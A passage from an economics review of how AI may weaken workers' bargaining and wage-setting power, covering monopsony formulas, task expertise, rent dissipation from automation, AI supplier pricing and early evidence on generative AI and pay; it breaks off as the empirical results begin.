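Workers also need to know about their alternatives to benefit from them. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (2024), Jäger, Roth and colleagues asked German employees how their pay would change if they had to switch employers, then compared the answers with what had happened to coworkers who lost their jobs. A worker whose pay would change by 10% expected a change of 1%. People seemed to assume that other firms pay about what their own firm does, so those at low-paying firms were too pessimistic. In an online experiment, the researchers told some participants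 what similar workers earned. Each 10-percentage-point increase in participants' estimates of their pay elsewhere made them 2.6 percentage points more likely to plan to quit. The researchers did not track whether participants actually left.

These mistaken beliefs could slow the feedback for a time. A worker who judges the market by her own wage would not notice at first that AI had cut pay everywhere else, and would keep asking for the old rate. Her employer, who hires in that market, would probably notice sooner.

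### Expert tasks and simple tasks

AI can change who is able to do a job by taking over only some of its tasks. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on pay depends on which tasks it removes. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* quotes their definition of expert tasks as "problem-solving and decision-making tasks requiring specialized knowledge and training." If software takes over those tasks, people with less training can do the remaining work, so more people compete for the job and pay falls, though employment can grow. If software takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises.

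The employer's fallback, f in the wage formula, can be another person as well as a machine. Software that simplifies a job makes that person cheaper to hire and easier to find.

Autor and Thompson find that wages rose and employment fell in occupations where automation had removed inexpert tasks, while wages fell and employment rose where it had removed expert ones. For example, software took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks were left largely with the harder work, such as tracking down discrepancies, and their wages rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks' wages fell and their numbers rose.

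An occupation's average wage can fall without anyone taking a pay cut, because newcomers with less training would lower the average by themselves. Autor and Thompson also separate the effect of expertise from the effect of having less work to do. If AI removed nearly all the tasks in a job, both simple and expert, there would be little work left for newcomers or existing workers to compete over.

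### When the firms that need people close

In the feedback example, every employer still wants workers, though less urgently. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, models what happens when some employers disappear. In the model, people and copies of an AI system form firms that compete to sell their output. The model has no bargaining. A worker earns more than her outside option only if people with her skills are scarce and some firm is willing to pay for them.

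The model separates competence, which is how well a person or an AI copy does the tasks, from coordination, which determines how output per worker changes as a firm grows. Human firms gain at first from dividing up the work, but beyond a certain size they lose more to meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims than they gain. AI copies might not have this problem. If their coordination passes a threshold, output per copy keeps rising as the firm grows, so a larger AI firm always has lower costs per unit of output than a smaller one.

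Wages can fall well before workers lose their jobs. In one example, fourteen people work as coders, writers and coordinators. Firms then gain access to AI that is about as good as the average person working alone. All fourteen people keep their jobs because a team of people with different strengths still outperforms the AI. But firms can run as many AI copies as they like, which expands output and lowers its price. The coders' and writers' pay drops from 4.15 to 2.90 times the cost of running one AI copy.

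In another example, people are 10% better than AI at every task. Small human firms survive alongside AI firms and pay their workers somewhat more than their outside option. Then AI improves only at coordination. Once it passes the threshold, huge AI firms can undercut the human firms. The human firms close, and wages fall to the outside option. The AI firms have no use for the workers' superior skills, because people coordinate less well than AI and poor coordination does more harm in a larger firm.

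The human firms may have produced only a small part of the industry's output, but their willingness to hire kept wages up. An industry in which AI does 95% of the work might therefore pay people well until AI takes over the last 5%. The model also keeps the outside option fixed. If human firms closed in many industries at once, the jobs that make up that option would disappear too.

Imas and colleagues present these as scenarios, not forecasts. Strictly, wages fall suddenly only in an unlimited market. In small markets, where a giant firm could not sell enough to benefit from its size, human firms can survive even against AI that is somewhat better than people at everything. Current AI systems are also well short of the threshold. In the experiments the paper cites, doubling the number of AI agents raised output by roughly 40 to 60%.

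### How AI could widen people's choices

AI could also improve workers' other choices, for example by making it cheaper to work for themselves. A designer who once needed a programmer and a bookkeeper to start a business may now need only software. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 field experiment in which individuals with AI matched the quality of two-person teams without it, and 2026 research which found that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other startups of the same age. Small teams can evidently do more than before, but a third more of these startups would have to open to employ as many people.

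Self-employed people's customers can use AI too. After generative AI arrived, online freelance platforms had fewer jobs, freelancers on them earned less, and the remaining jobs were more complex. So even if AI makes the work easier, someone who leaves an employer to freelance may find it harder to sell their services.

AI might also improve job search. The German experiment suggests that learning what similar workers earn makes people more ambitious, and a chatbot with accurate local pay data could tell anyone who asked. The evidence so far shows how many job seekers use AI, but not whether it helps them. Fofanah cites an August 2026 survey of 500 American job seekers by the company Gdoc.io, which found that 36% used AI in their search and that a fifth of those let it send applications automatically. If most applicants did this, employers would receive far more applications for the same number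 of openings, and the average person's chance of getting a job would be no better.

When software takes over the expert part of a job, people who previously lacked the expertise gain another choice of work, but workers already in the job lose pay. Autor and Thompson's employment results show that earlier automation opened up jobs in this way. Generative AI has not clearly had the same effect. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which employment of junior staff fell in occupations exposed to AI while employment of senior staff held steady, the opposite of what easier entry should produce.

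New kinds of work also give workers more choices. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) find that new work adds jobs and also creates new forms of expertise that employers pay extra for. It tends to appear where and when demand has jumped. They think this helps explain why labor's share of income held up through decades of automation. But the extra pay depends on the expertise being scarce. A new specialty can stay scarce for a long time when people need years of training to learn it. Once an AI system has learned it, firms can make as many copies of the system as they are willing to run.

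## Employers' power to set wages

Many people never negotiate their pay. A warehouse, for example, advertises a job at a fixed wage, and applicants take it or look elsewhere. Economists call this wage posting. Employers who post wages can still pay people less than the revenue they bring in. Economists usually explain this by monopsony power, an employer's ability to cut wages without losing all its workers.

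Joan Robinson introduced the word "monopsony" in 1933, from the Greek for a single buyer. But an employer can have monopsony power over wages even in a city with many competing employers. If a supermarket cut its pay by 1%, a few cashiers would leave, but most would stay because they live nearby, like the hours or don't know of a better job.

### Why one more worker costs more than her wage

Suppose a warehouse pays ten packers $20 an hour, and each adds $30 an hour to its revenue. To attract an eleventh, it would have to offer $21. It can't easily pay her more than the others, so all ten would get the extra dollar too. Hiring her would therefore cost $31 an hour, $21 for her and $10 for her coworkers. She would add only $30 to revenue, so the warehouse doesn't hire her, even though she would work for $21.

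The firm-level labor supply elasticity, written η, measures an employer's power to set wages. It is the percentage change in a firm's workforce when that firm alone changes its wage by one percent. If a 5% raise brings a warehouse 10% more packers, its η is 2.

The wage follows from this number. Take a firm with L workers at wage w. One more worker is an increase of 1/L, so the wage has to rise by a fraction 1/(ηL), or w/(ηL) dollars. Paying that to all L workers costs w/η. The full cost of one more worker is then w + w/η, and the firm keeps hiring until this equals what the worker adds to revenue, her marginal revenue product (MRP). Solving for the wage gives

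w = η/(1 + η) × MRP

At η = 4 the worker gets 80% of what she adds, and at η = 2 she gets two thirds. The markdown, which is the gap between what she adds and her wage as a percentage of the wage, is 1/η, so it is 25% at η = 4 and 50% at η = 2. If η were infinite, even the smallest pay cut would make every worker leave, and workers would receive everything they add.

Employers in this position often complain of labor shortages. The warehouse makes $10 an hour on every packer and would happily take more at $20, but nobody else will come at that price. As Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, points out, the firm could end the shortage by raising pay, but it would earn less. (It might instead automate the work it can't staff.)

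### Two ways for AI to cut the wage

AI can reduce what a worker adds to revenue, or it can reduce η, so that fewer people leave when pay is low. The table applies the formula to a worker who adds $100 an hour before AI arrives.

| Case | Worker's product | η | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 4 | 80 |
| AI lowers her product | 75 | 4 | 60 |
| AI lowers η | 100 | 2 | 66.67 |
| AI lowers both | 75 | 2 | 50 |
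| AI raises her product but lowers η | 120 | 2 | 80 |

If η alone had fallen, a legal minimum wage of $80 an hour would restore her old pay, because she still brings in $100. If the amount she brings in had fallen to $75, the employer would lose $5 an hour by keeping her at that wage, and would probably let her go. Helping her would then take public money, or training for work in which people add more value.

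When low η is the problem, making it easier to change jobs also helps. Caldwell and colleagues cite a reform in the United Arab Emirates that let migrant workers move more freely when their contracts ended. It raised η from 1 to 2.5, which under the formula raises a worker's wage from 50% to 71% of her product. American employers often make changing jobs harder by having employees, even fast-food workers, sign non-compete agreements that forbid them to join a rival.

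In the last row of the table, her pay stays at $80 while the markdown doubles from 25% to 50%. Someone looking only at wage statistics would not see that her employer had gained power over her.

### What gives employers this power, and how AI could change it

The simplest source of this power is a small number of employers. In a standard model of competition among a few large firms, a firm's η equals the local market's elasticity of labor supply divided by the firm's share of the market's workers. If the market's elasticity is 0.5, a firm with a quarter of the workers has an η of 2, and one with an eighth has an η of 4. AI would lower η if it drove smaller employers out of business, as in the scenario where giant AI firms undercut human ones. It would raise η if cheap software let many more small firms open and hire.

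Employers can have power over wages even where there are many of them, because workers differ in how much they care about things like commute, schedule, coworkers and boss. An employer can cut pay and lose the workers who would just as soon work elsewhere, but keep those for whom, according to NBER's *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets*, the job is the best they could hope to find. Caldwell and colleagues think these differences are probably the main source of employers' power. AI could make jobs more alike, for example by letting more people work from home or by having the same software direct the work at every warehouse. Workers would then have less reason to accept low pay at one firm. But an employee who has spent two years adapting an AI assistant to her work has a new reason to stay if she can't take it with her.

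Finding another job also takes effort, and most people know of only a few openings. In one of Kline's examples, η is proportional to the number of rival offers each worker receives, so if one offer gives an η of 2, two give an η of 4. AI could raise pay a good deal by finding suitable openings for people or helping firms approach their rivals' staff, but it would lower pay if it filled those openings itself.

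Evidence from online job markets suggests that easier job search may not fix the problem of employers' power to set wages. Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where workers choose among small tasks from many employers. In an experiment that Caldwell and colleagues review, researchers offered workers randomly chosen rates of 5 to 15 cents for each image they classified. Higher rates attracted more workers, but η was only about 0.1. Economists once expected the internet to end the difficulty of finding work, and Caldwell and colleagues warn against expecting the same of the latest technology.

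AI job-search tools have had mixed effects so far. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studies an online labor market where some workers gained access to a tool that wrote their cover letters. The tool considerably changed what employers could learn from the letters, but hiring rates, workers' average wage bids and the winning bids stayed about the same.

Better matching could even strengthen employers. *Firms' Wage-Setting Power* (2025) describes a model in which firms post wages and workers decide where to apply. When workers and firms sort closely by type, firms barely compete on wages for any given worker and can keep nearly the whole surplus, even if η is high. An AI recruiter that sent each applicant to the firm where she fitted best might have this effect.

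### Where the employer's AI fallback enters

In the Nash formula, the profit the employer could make by using AI, f, directly lowers the wage. The monopsony formula doesn't include f because the employer sets one wage for all workers without negotiating, so what the employer would get if talks with a particular worker failed doesn't matter.

AI can still affect the posted wage by changing how much a worker is worth to the firm. In Imas and colleagues' model, hiring a worker with the same abilities as an AI system saves the firm the cost of running one copy of that system, so the firm has no reason to pay her more than that.

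Suppose a firm has more positions than it can fill, and a person in any of them brings in $100 an hour. If AI could earn $30 an hour in the same position, hiring a person adds only $70. At η = 4, the posted wage falls from $80 to $56. It falls by 80 cents for each dollar AI could earn (f), compared with 50 cents in the Nash example with equal weights.

But the posted wage can't fall this far without people leaving. If η stayed at 4 throughout and only this firm cut pay by 30%, about three-quarters of its staff would leave and AI would do their work. (Fewer would leave if other employers cut pay too.) In Nash bargaining, the option of using AI can hold down pay even if the employer never uses it. By contrast, an employer that posts wages gains from cutting pay only if it is ready to replace the workers who quit with AI. Pay cuts and AI use should therefore appear together at firms that post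 wages, but not necessarily at firms that bargain.

Many workplaces fall between posting wages and bargaining over them. German evidence cited by Caldwell and colleagues suggests that most firms are willing to pay equally productive workers different amounts, but that many employees don't negotiate even when they have another offer. Kline describes models in which a firm commits to a maximum wage and then bargains below it. The firm chooses that maximum much as a monopsonist chooses a posted wage, so the bargaining and wage-posting models are more similar than they seem. Bargaining is probably more common in well-paid professions. Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School told Quartz (2026) that junior lawyers who could once demand 20% of what they billed now take 10%, because the firm can use AI instead. Keum was illustrating the mechanism, not reporting survey results.

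AI may also help employers set each worker's wage separately instead of posting one wage for all. Caldwell and colleagues note that algorithms could identify which workers are likely to leave. An employer could then give raises only to those workers and pay everyone else just enough to stay. The warehouse would hire its eleventh packer, because paying her $21 would no longer require raising the other ten packers' pay. Employment would rise, but the employer would keep nearly all the surplus. Laws that require equal pay for similar work would limit this practice. Helping people find other jobs would do less for those with strong reasons to stay.

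### How much power employers have

Caldwell and colleagues collected 73 studies of η from many countries and industries. The median estimate is 1.9, and the middle half of the estimates lie between 1.2 and 3.7. By the formula, the typical worker gets 66% of what she adds, and the middle half of the estimates give 55% to 79%. The average German factory in Byambasuren's robot study, with a markdown of 27%, would have an η of about 3.7.

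Ideally, researchers would set wages at random and record who joined and who left. The Mexican government did something close to this when it recruited staff for a regional development program, and the resulting estimate of η was 2.15. More often, researchers look for a pay change that a single firm made for outside reasons. When they can see only who leaves, they measure how strongly departures respond to the wage (the separation elasticity) and double it to estimate η. Doubling works if the firm stays the same size and hiring responds to pay as strongly as departures do.

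Estimates of η depend heavily on the method. Studies of outside changes in pay have a median of 1.4, while studies of how pay and employment change when demand for a firm's products rises have a median of 3.9. Firms in the second group may also recruit harder or improve conditions when they have more orders, which would make workers look more responsive to pay than they are. One comparison found an η of 1 to 2 in the short run and 4 to 6 in the long run, since people need time to find other jobs. An employer who cuts pay may therefore seem to have much less power after five years than after one.

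*Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), which combines earlier reviews, finds a smaller effect. Studies that infer η from how wages vary with employment give a median of around 14. The direct estimates, once corrected, imply that firms could pay workers about 12% less than the value they add, or an η of roughly 7.

Employers have reasons not to use all their power over wages, so even a reliable estimate of η is not enough to work out what a firm pays. Caldwell and colleagues therefore warn against inferring markdowns from elasticities, or elasticities from markdowns. Underpaid staff may work less hard, and they notice what their colleagues earn. At one large American retailer, employees' decisions to quit depended strongly on the pay of close coworkers and only weakly on pay elsewhere. Some national chains pay the same wage in every town, whatever the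 local competition for workers.

Employers can start using wage-setting power they previously left unused. A study by Acemoglu and colleagues, cited in the review, found that when managers with business degrees took over firms in the United States and Denmark, wages fell, more workers quit and profits rose, with no change in productivity. The firms had apparently been able to pay less even before the new managers arrived. Pay-setting software designed to maximize profit could have a similar effect without changing η.

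Workers' share of national income also gives reason to doubt that employers use their full power. If they did, the formula implies that with an η of 3, the mean of the 73 studies, workers would receive 47% to 60% of national income. The lower figure is well below what they actually receive. Kline similarly objects that many estimates imply implausibly large profit margins.

### Germany's minimum wage as a test

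On January 1, 2015, Germany introduced its first national minimum wage, €8.50 an hour. According to *Firms' Risk Adjustments to Minimum Wage* (2024), about 11.3% of jobs paid less than that in April 2014, but only 2.7% did a year later.

Under monopsony theory, a minimum wage of $25 would lower the cost of an eleventh packer at the warehouse from $31 to $25, because the other ten would already be getting $25. The firm would hire as long as another packer added more than $25. With enough applicants, it would keep hiring until the last one added just $25, and the markdown would disappear.

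Faia, Lochner and Schoefer (2026), in *Monopsony, Markdowns, and Minimum Wages*, calculated how much German firms' markdowns should have changed if the model were right, and then measured what happened. Markdowns moved only 0 to 25% as much as predicted. The researchers give four possible explanations:

1. Markdowns mostly come from something other than monopsony. A firm that spends heavily on recruiting and training, for example, needs to earn more from each worker than it pays her.
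2. The markdowns are wrong. Nobody observes directly what a worker adds, so researchers estimate it from firms' accounts, and the results can change a lot with the assumptions.
3. The minimum wage left many firms short of workers. If too few people apply at $25, the warehouse can't hire until the gap closes, and part of the markdown remains.
4. The standard model is not a complete or realistic description of the labor market.

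Research from South Africa shows that the third explanation is at least possible. *When do employers share?* (Bassier and Budlender, 2025) finds that when firms bound by a minimum wage become more productive, they neither raise pay nor hire more people, and the gain goes into a larger markdown. We would expect this if these firms already employed everyone willing to work for them at the minimum wage. AI that made such workers more productive might then not raise their pay.

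Other German evidence fits the monopsony model better. Martin Popp, of Germany's Institute for Employment Research, finds that minimum wages for particular industries reduced employment where many firms competed for workers but increased it where a few firms dominated. Estimates cited in *How has labour market power evolved?* (2021) show that employers have a lot of power to set wages in hotels and restaurants but little in low-wage manufacturing such as food production.

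Total employment alone doesn't show whether employers have the power to set wages. *Long-Term Employment Effects of the Minimum Wage in Germany* (2023) reports that most studies of the country's national minimum wage found small job losses or none. That fits monopsony, but it would also fit a competitive market in which customers accept higher prices and firms can't easily replace workers.

The German results support the idea that some employers can hold pay down, but they cast doubt on whether the formula accurately predicts by how much. If AI halved η from 4 to 2, wages might fall by less than the 17% in the table. A minimum wage might also recover less of the markdown than the model predicts.

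### Has employers' power grown?

Some research suggests that American employers have less power over wages than they did in the 1980s. Bardóczy, Bornstein and Salgado (2026), in *Monopsony Power and the Transmission of Monetary Policy*, study why large local employers change their payrolls less than other firms when interest rates change. In their model, this decline in power has made the economy's output about 10% more responsive to interest rates.

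They infer that decline from the number and size of local employers. An earlier draft, by Bardóczy, Bornstein and colleagues (2024), cites an index of concentration that fell from 0.16 in 1980 to 0.11 in 2020, roughly equivalent to going from six equal-sized employers in a local industry to nine. Fewer than 6% of firms still account for 40% of local employment, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Labor Market Power Shapes the Impact of Monetary Policy*. The index also leaves out tastes and the difficulty of job search, so η could have fallen even as the number of employers grew.

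Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein directly estimated the gap between what workers added and what they were paid in American manufacturing from 1976 to 2014. On average, workers received 65% of what they added. Caldwell and colleagues report that the gap narrowed from the late 1970s to the early 2000s, consistent with the fall in concentration, but has since widened. The two measures therefore conflict mainly about the period since 2000, and the estimates of the gap cover only manufacturing.

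Accounts of a longer rise in employers' power usually start with pay. Quartz cites the Economic Policy Institute's finding that productivity has grown about eight times as fast as typical workers' pay since 1979, and links this gap to workers' loss of bargaining power. But the gap can also grow because the highest earners' pay rises faster than everyone else's. And when a union loses members, employers can pay less even if η hasn't changed, so workers can lose bargaining power even while the number of local employers grows.

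Caldwell and colleagues say little is known about how η has changed, even in recent decades. Its short-term changes are better documented. When jobs are scarce in a recession, fewer people quit and departures respond less to pay, which gives employers more power. The tight labor market after the COVID-19 pandemic had the opposite effect, and low-paid workers moved to better-paying firms. If AI made openings scarce, it would probably affect η much as a recession does. Departures have already become less responsive to pay in occupations more exposed to generative AI.

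## Which jobs firms automate and who keeps the gains

Most of the workers in the earlier examples kept their jobs but lost pay. When firms replace people, they have a reason to start with workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that American firms did this for decades, and that it cost workers a lot while adding little to the country's productivity.

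### When a machine pays for the firm but not for society

Suppose a clerk could produce and earn $20 an hour in the next best job open to her. Her employer pays her $27, so $7 of her wage is rent. A machine can do her work for $24 an hour, so the firm buys it and saves $3. The clerk takes the $20 job and loses $7. The firm and the clerk together are $4 worse off, because the machine costs $24 and the hour of work it frees up produces only $20.

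Automation is wasteful in this way whenever the machine costs between $20 and $27. If it cost $18, the firm would save $9 and the clerk would still lose $7, for a net gain of $2.

A clerk who earned no rent would cost $20, and the firm would not buy the $24 machine. So even if inventors produced machines for high-rent and low-rent jobs alike, firms would automate more of the high-rent ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting loss of rents "rent dissipation". They mean rents that come from bargaining, union contracts, licensing rules, or an employer's need to keep staff from slacking. High pay for a scarce skill is not a rent, because the worker would earn as much elsewhere. Extra pay for dangerous work is not a rent either, because a machine that takes over the work also spares somebody the danger.

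In this model, losing overpaid jobs to automation makes the economy less efficient because it pushes people into jobs where they produce less. A firm hires until the last worker adds just what she costs, so a job that pays $27 an hour also produces $27 an hour. There are too few such jobs even before automation.

### The American evidence, 1980 to 2016

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race or ethnicity, and immigrant status, and estimated the share of each group's tasks that machines had taken over. For each of 49 industries, they counted only the part of the fall in the labor share that they could predict from the use of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery. They assigned these losses to the groups that had done each industry's routine work in 1980. Groups with postgraduate degrees lost few of their tasks, while groups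 in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20%.

When a group lost an extra 10 percentage points of its tasks, its average wage tended to fall by about 20% relative to other groups, after adjusting for education, sex and changes in industry.

To find out how much of this was lost rent, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared wage losses within each group. The lowest-paid members probably earn no rent, so they should lose only because demand for their kind of work has fallen. Better-paid members should lose their rents as well, except perhaps at the very top, where machines can't do some jobs. A graph of wage changes from the lowest-paid to the highest-paid should therefore be U-shaped, and the measured changes fit that pattern. For every 10 points of lost tasks, wages fell by about 16% in the lower part of a group, by 25 to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles, and by about as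 much at the 99th percentile as at the bottom. The extra loss higher up implies that the automated jobs had paid 37% more than the workers could get elsewhere, or 28% after adjusting for differences in job quality.

Another method measures whether people moved out of high-rent jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo tried several ways to identify those jobs. Using pay differences between industries and occupations, they estimated that the automated jobs had paid 39% above workers' alternatives. Using the pay people lose after a layoff, they estimated 20%. They also used quit rates, since people rarely leave a job that pays a rent but have no special reason to stay in one that pays extra for unpleasant work. Quit rates gave estimates of 28% and 45%. Their central estimate is 35%, the same premium as the clerk's $27 over $20.

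In a model of the whole economy, automation accounts for 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980, and lost rents make up about a fifth of that. Displaced workers compete for other people's jobs, which spreads the fall in demand across groups, but the groups that held the rents bear the whole loss of them. In the model, automation lowers the real wages of men without a college degree by 8%, compared with 2.4% if no rents were lost.

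Automation's cost savings raised productivity by 3% over the whole period, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60 to 90% of this gain. The clerk's case gives similar percentages. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automating a task saves 30% of its cost, so the firm saves $8.10 of the clerk's $27, and her $7 loss offsets 86% of that saving. If her rent were 20% of what she could earn elsewhere, she would be paid $24, the firm would save $7.20, and her $4 loss would offset 56%.

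The 30% figure comes from data on industrial robots, because Acemoglu and Restrepo had no comparable data for other technologies. If a machine saved 60% of the clerk's wage, her loss would offset only 43% of the saving. AI that does office work for a few dollars an hour would save even more, though the clerk would lose no less. The 60 to 90% range is therefore a poor guide to AI's effect on productivity.

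### If the clerk could take a pay cut

The clerk might offer to work for $23, which is less than the machine costs and still $3 more than she could earn elsewhere. In the Nash formula, the employer's option to automate lowers her wage in this way. Acemoglu and Restrepo rule this out by assuming that each job's rent is fixed. They include a bargaining model as one possible source of rents, but the employer in that model gets nothing if talks fail, so he can't threaten to use the machine.

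Some rents are hard to cut. Suppose the clerk could make $7 an hour on the side by neglecting her work, with a 50% chance that her employer catches her and she has to take the $20 job. Under a formula in the paper's supplement, she will do her work only if she earns at least $27, so she would start to slack if the employer cut her pay to $23. But if monitoring software raised the chance of catching her to 70%, $23 would be enough, and the employer would no longer want the $24 machine. AI could therefore reduce her rent without replacing her.

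The two methods of measuring lost rents help check the assumption. The wage-based method counts both pay cuts and lost jobs, while the other counts only moves between jobs. If pay cuts had been common, the wage-based estimate should be much larger, but at 37% it falls within the other method's range of 20 to 45%. That range is wide, though, and if the true figure for moves between jobs is 20%, nearly half of the lost rent could have come from pay cuts, some of them due to weaker unions. The argument also doesn't require rents to be completely rigid, since a clerk who accepts $25 will still lose her job to the $24 machine.

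The estimates also assume that machines took over only routine work, which fits poorly with AI that drafts, designs and analyzes. Acemoglu and Restrepo find some signs that rent losses were larger early in the period, as expected if firms automated the highest-rent jobs first. That wave of automation largely spared many office professions, so workers in them may still have large rents to lose.

### When employers have power over wages

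*Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Labor Market Power* (Balmaceda, 2025) concludes that firms automate low-rent jobs, which looks like the opposite conclusion only because "rent" here means the employer's profit on a worker. If the clerk's work brings in $30 an hour, an employer who pays her $27 makes $3 and would make $6 with the $24 machine, so he automates. An employer with few competitors might pay her $21 and make $9, so he keeps her. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model too, the better-paid of two equally productive clerks is more likely to lose her job.

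Balmaceda also finds that firms automate too much when people are more productive than machines, because a firm shares what a worker brings in but keeps everything a machine brings in. An employer's power over wages reduces this excess automation, but the clerk in the example gives up $6 an hour to keep her job. A tax of more than $3 an hour on the machine would save her job without the pay cut. But if the government could tax only technology in general, the tax would also discourage AI that helps workers, and their wages would fall.

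The papers disagree about whether employers with monopsony power automate more or less. Acemoglu and Restrepo expect more, and the warehouse example from the discussion of monopsony shows why. Hiring each extra packer raises everyone's hourly pay by a dollar, so the tenth packer costs the warehouse $29 an hour, which is her $20 wage plus a $1 raise for each of the other nine. If a machine can do a packer's work for $25 an hour, the warehouse replaces her. It also replaces the ninth packer, who costs $27, even though she would have worked for $19, which is less than the machine costs. The warehouse ends up with eight packers at $18 an hour.

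Firms in Balmaceda's model make a single choice for each type of worker, either to recruit or to automate, so they can't replace people one at a time like this. They can also automate only a limited number of jobs. With $30 of revenue per packer, the warehouse would make $100 an hour from ten packers and $50 from ten machines, so it would keep all ten people.

For most office work, Acemoglu and Restrepo's assumptions seem more realistic than Balmaceda's. A firm can give AI some of its invoices and leave the rest to its staff, and it can run as many copies of the AI as it will pay for. Balmaceda's all-or-nothing choice makes more sense when a firm has to hand over a whole function, such as a call center, because running two systems side by side would cost too much. Balmaceda's model also fits poorly because generative AI only assists the people a firm has hired, and a separate technology replaces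 them.

Balmaceda compared 722 American local labor markets and found that those where job vacancies were concentrated among a few employers were less likely to have a company that installs industrial robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration went with a 5 to 7.5 percentage point lower chance of having one. Places with few employers differ from big cities in many other ways, and controlling for such differences shrinks the estimates by roughly two-thirds to three-quarters. Countries where manufacturers have larger markdowns (the gap between what a worker adds to revenue and what the worker is paid) also import fewer robots, but this link is not statistically significant after controlling for national income and is close to zero among rich countries.

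### Who receives what workers lose

In the opening example, the clerk loses $7 and the firm saves $3. Nobody gains the other $4, which pays for the materials, energy and labor needed to build and run the machine. The firm may not keep its $3. If competitors buy the same machine, they will cut prices until the saving reaches customers, as happens in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

That calculation assumes that the machine sells for what it costs to make and run, but AI may sell for much more. Suppose software can do the clerk's work with $2 an hour of computing. Whatever the software's price, using $2 of resources to free up an hour worth $20 is a gain of $18, and the price determines who gets it.

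| Case | Cost | Price | Employer and customers | Supplier | Clerk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive machine, sold at cost | 24 | 24 | +3 | 0 | −7 | −4 |
| Cheap AI, many suppliers | 2 | 2 | +25 | 0 | −7 | +18 |
| Cheap AI, one supplier | 2 | 26 | +1 | +24 | −7 | +18 |

When many suppliers compete, an employer who dislikes one supplier's terms can switch to another, so nobody gains the leverage the clerk lost. But a sole supplier can threaten to withhold something the employer needs, much as the clerk once could.

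In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) work out how much such a supplier could charge. In their main model, a foreign company sells AI to firms in a small country, and the AI replaces all of their less skilled workers. A firm will buy the AI only if it costs no more than going back to people. If the supplier charges only for use, the most it can charge is therefore the amount the firm saves on staff. If AI replaces a clerk who costs $27 and no other costs change, the limit is $27. If someone also has to spend $5 worth of time checking the output, the limit falls to $22.

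The most an AI supplier can charge falls once other firms have adopted AI too. The displaced clerks crowd into other kinds of work, which lowers their pay. A firm that gave up AI could then hire one for perhaps $23, and the supplier can't charge more than that. Hiring displaced workers is the employer's outside option in bargaining with the supplier, so their low pay helps the employer get a better price.

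The AI supplier often does best by charging as much for use as firms will pay, unless high prices shrink the country's income so much that sales fall. It can also charge a flat fee for access. This fee keeps some firms out of the market, which leaves customers with less choice, and it lowers the maximum the supplier can charge for use. If a regulator caps only one of these fees, the supplier can raise the other.

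In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a rise in the price of AI can hurt the workers it displaced. Workers threatened by a technology normally benefit when it gets more expensive, because firms use less of it. But once firms have switched to AI, a small price increase doesn't lead them to rehire anyone, and it raises the price of what they sell. Cheap AI first lowers the displaced workers' pay, and the later price increase then raises their cost of living, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". The workers may avoid the second harm, because more expensive AI also shrinks the industry that uses it, and that industry's skilled workers move to where the displaced workers now work. If the two kinds of workers depend on each other there, the displaced workers' wages rise and may keep up with prices.

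The supplier is foreign, so its profits leave the country, and national income can fall even though AI has made production cheaper. A domestic supplier's profits would stay in the country, but they might not reach the clerk.

Athey and Scott Morton's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure what AI companies charge. They note that competition could hold prices down, as could open models, which anyone can download and run. If a free model could do the clerk's work, a supplier could charge extra only for what its own model did better. They also warn that a country that stops doing a kind of work may find the skills expensive to rebuild, which would weaken its bargaining position. The same could happen to a firm that dismisses its clerks. A few years later, there may be nobody left who knows the work and would do it for $23, so only a rival AI supplier could keep the price down.

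## Pay and job mobility since generative AI

Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, reached the general public on November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. It can do parts of office work that earlier machines did not do. If it weakens workers' bargaining position, pay should suffer in the occupations whose tasks it can do, perhaps before anyone loses a job. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found this pattern in American data. Other researchers disagree about what has happened to pay and how much of the change AI has caused.

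### Comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT

Azar and colleagues compare occupations by their AI exposure, the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up. Cleaning and transport jobs have low exposure, while programming and office administration have high exposure. They base exposure on what each occupation involved before ChatGPT, so firms' later reactions to it can't affect the measure.

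The study uses two sources of data. A government survey of employers gives the median hourly wage and number of workers for each occupation in each industry from 2018 to 2025. The other source is Revelio, a company that collects online résumés and professional profiles, which show who joined and left each firm up to June 2026. Résumés rarely list pay, so Revelio estimates starting wages from job ads, salary websites, visa applications and a household survey. The study limits both sources to industries that rely heavily on office work, such as finance, information and professional services.

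Suppose a bank's clerks and security guards got similar percentage raises until 2022, and the clerks then fell behind. A bad year for the bank can't explain the gap, because both groups work there. In the Revelio data, the researchers make many such comparisons within the same firm and year, after removing changes that affected a whole city. In the government data, they compare occupations within the same industry. These comparisons remove much of the effect of interest rates and other business conditions, which hit some firms and industries harder than others.

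Remote work is another possible cause, since it spread shortly before ChatGPT's release and in many of the occupations more exposed to AI. To account for this, the researchers allowed pay to change differently in occupations whose job ads often offered remote work in 2021 and 2022. Pay in more and less exposed occupations had moved together before ChatGPT, which makes it more likely that something around the end of 2022 caused the later gap.

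### Lower pay and fewer job moves

The main results compare an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the 10th. In the government data, the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up is about 60 percentage points higher in the first occupation than in the second.

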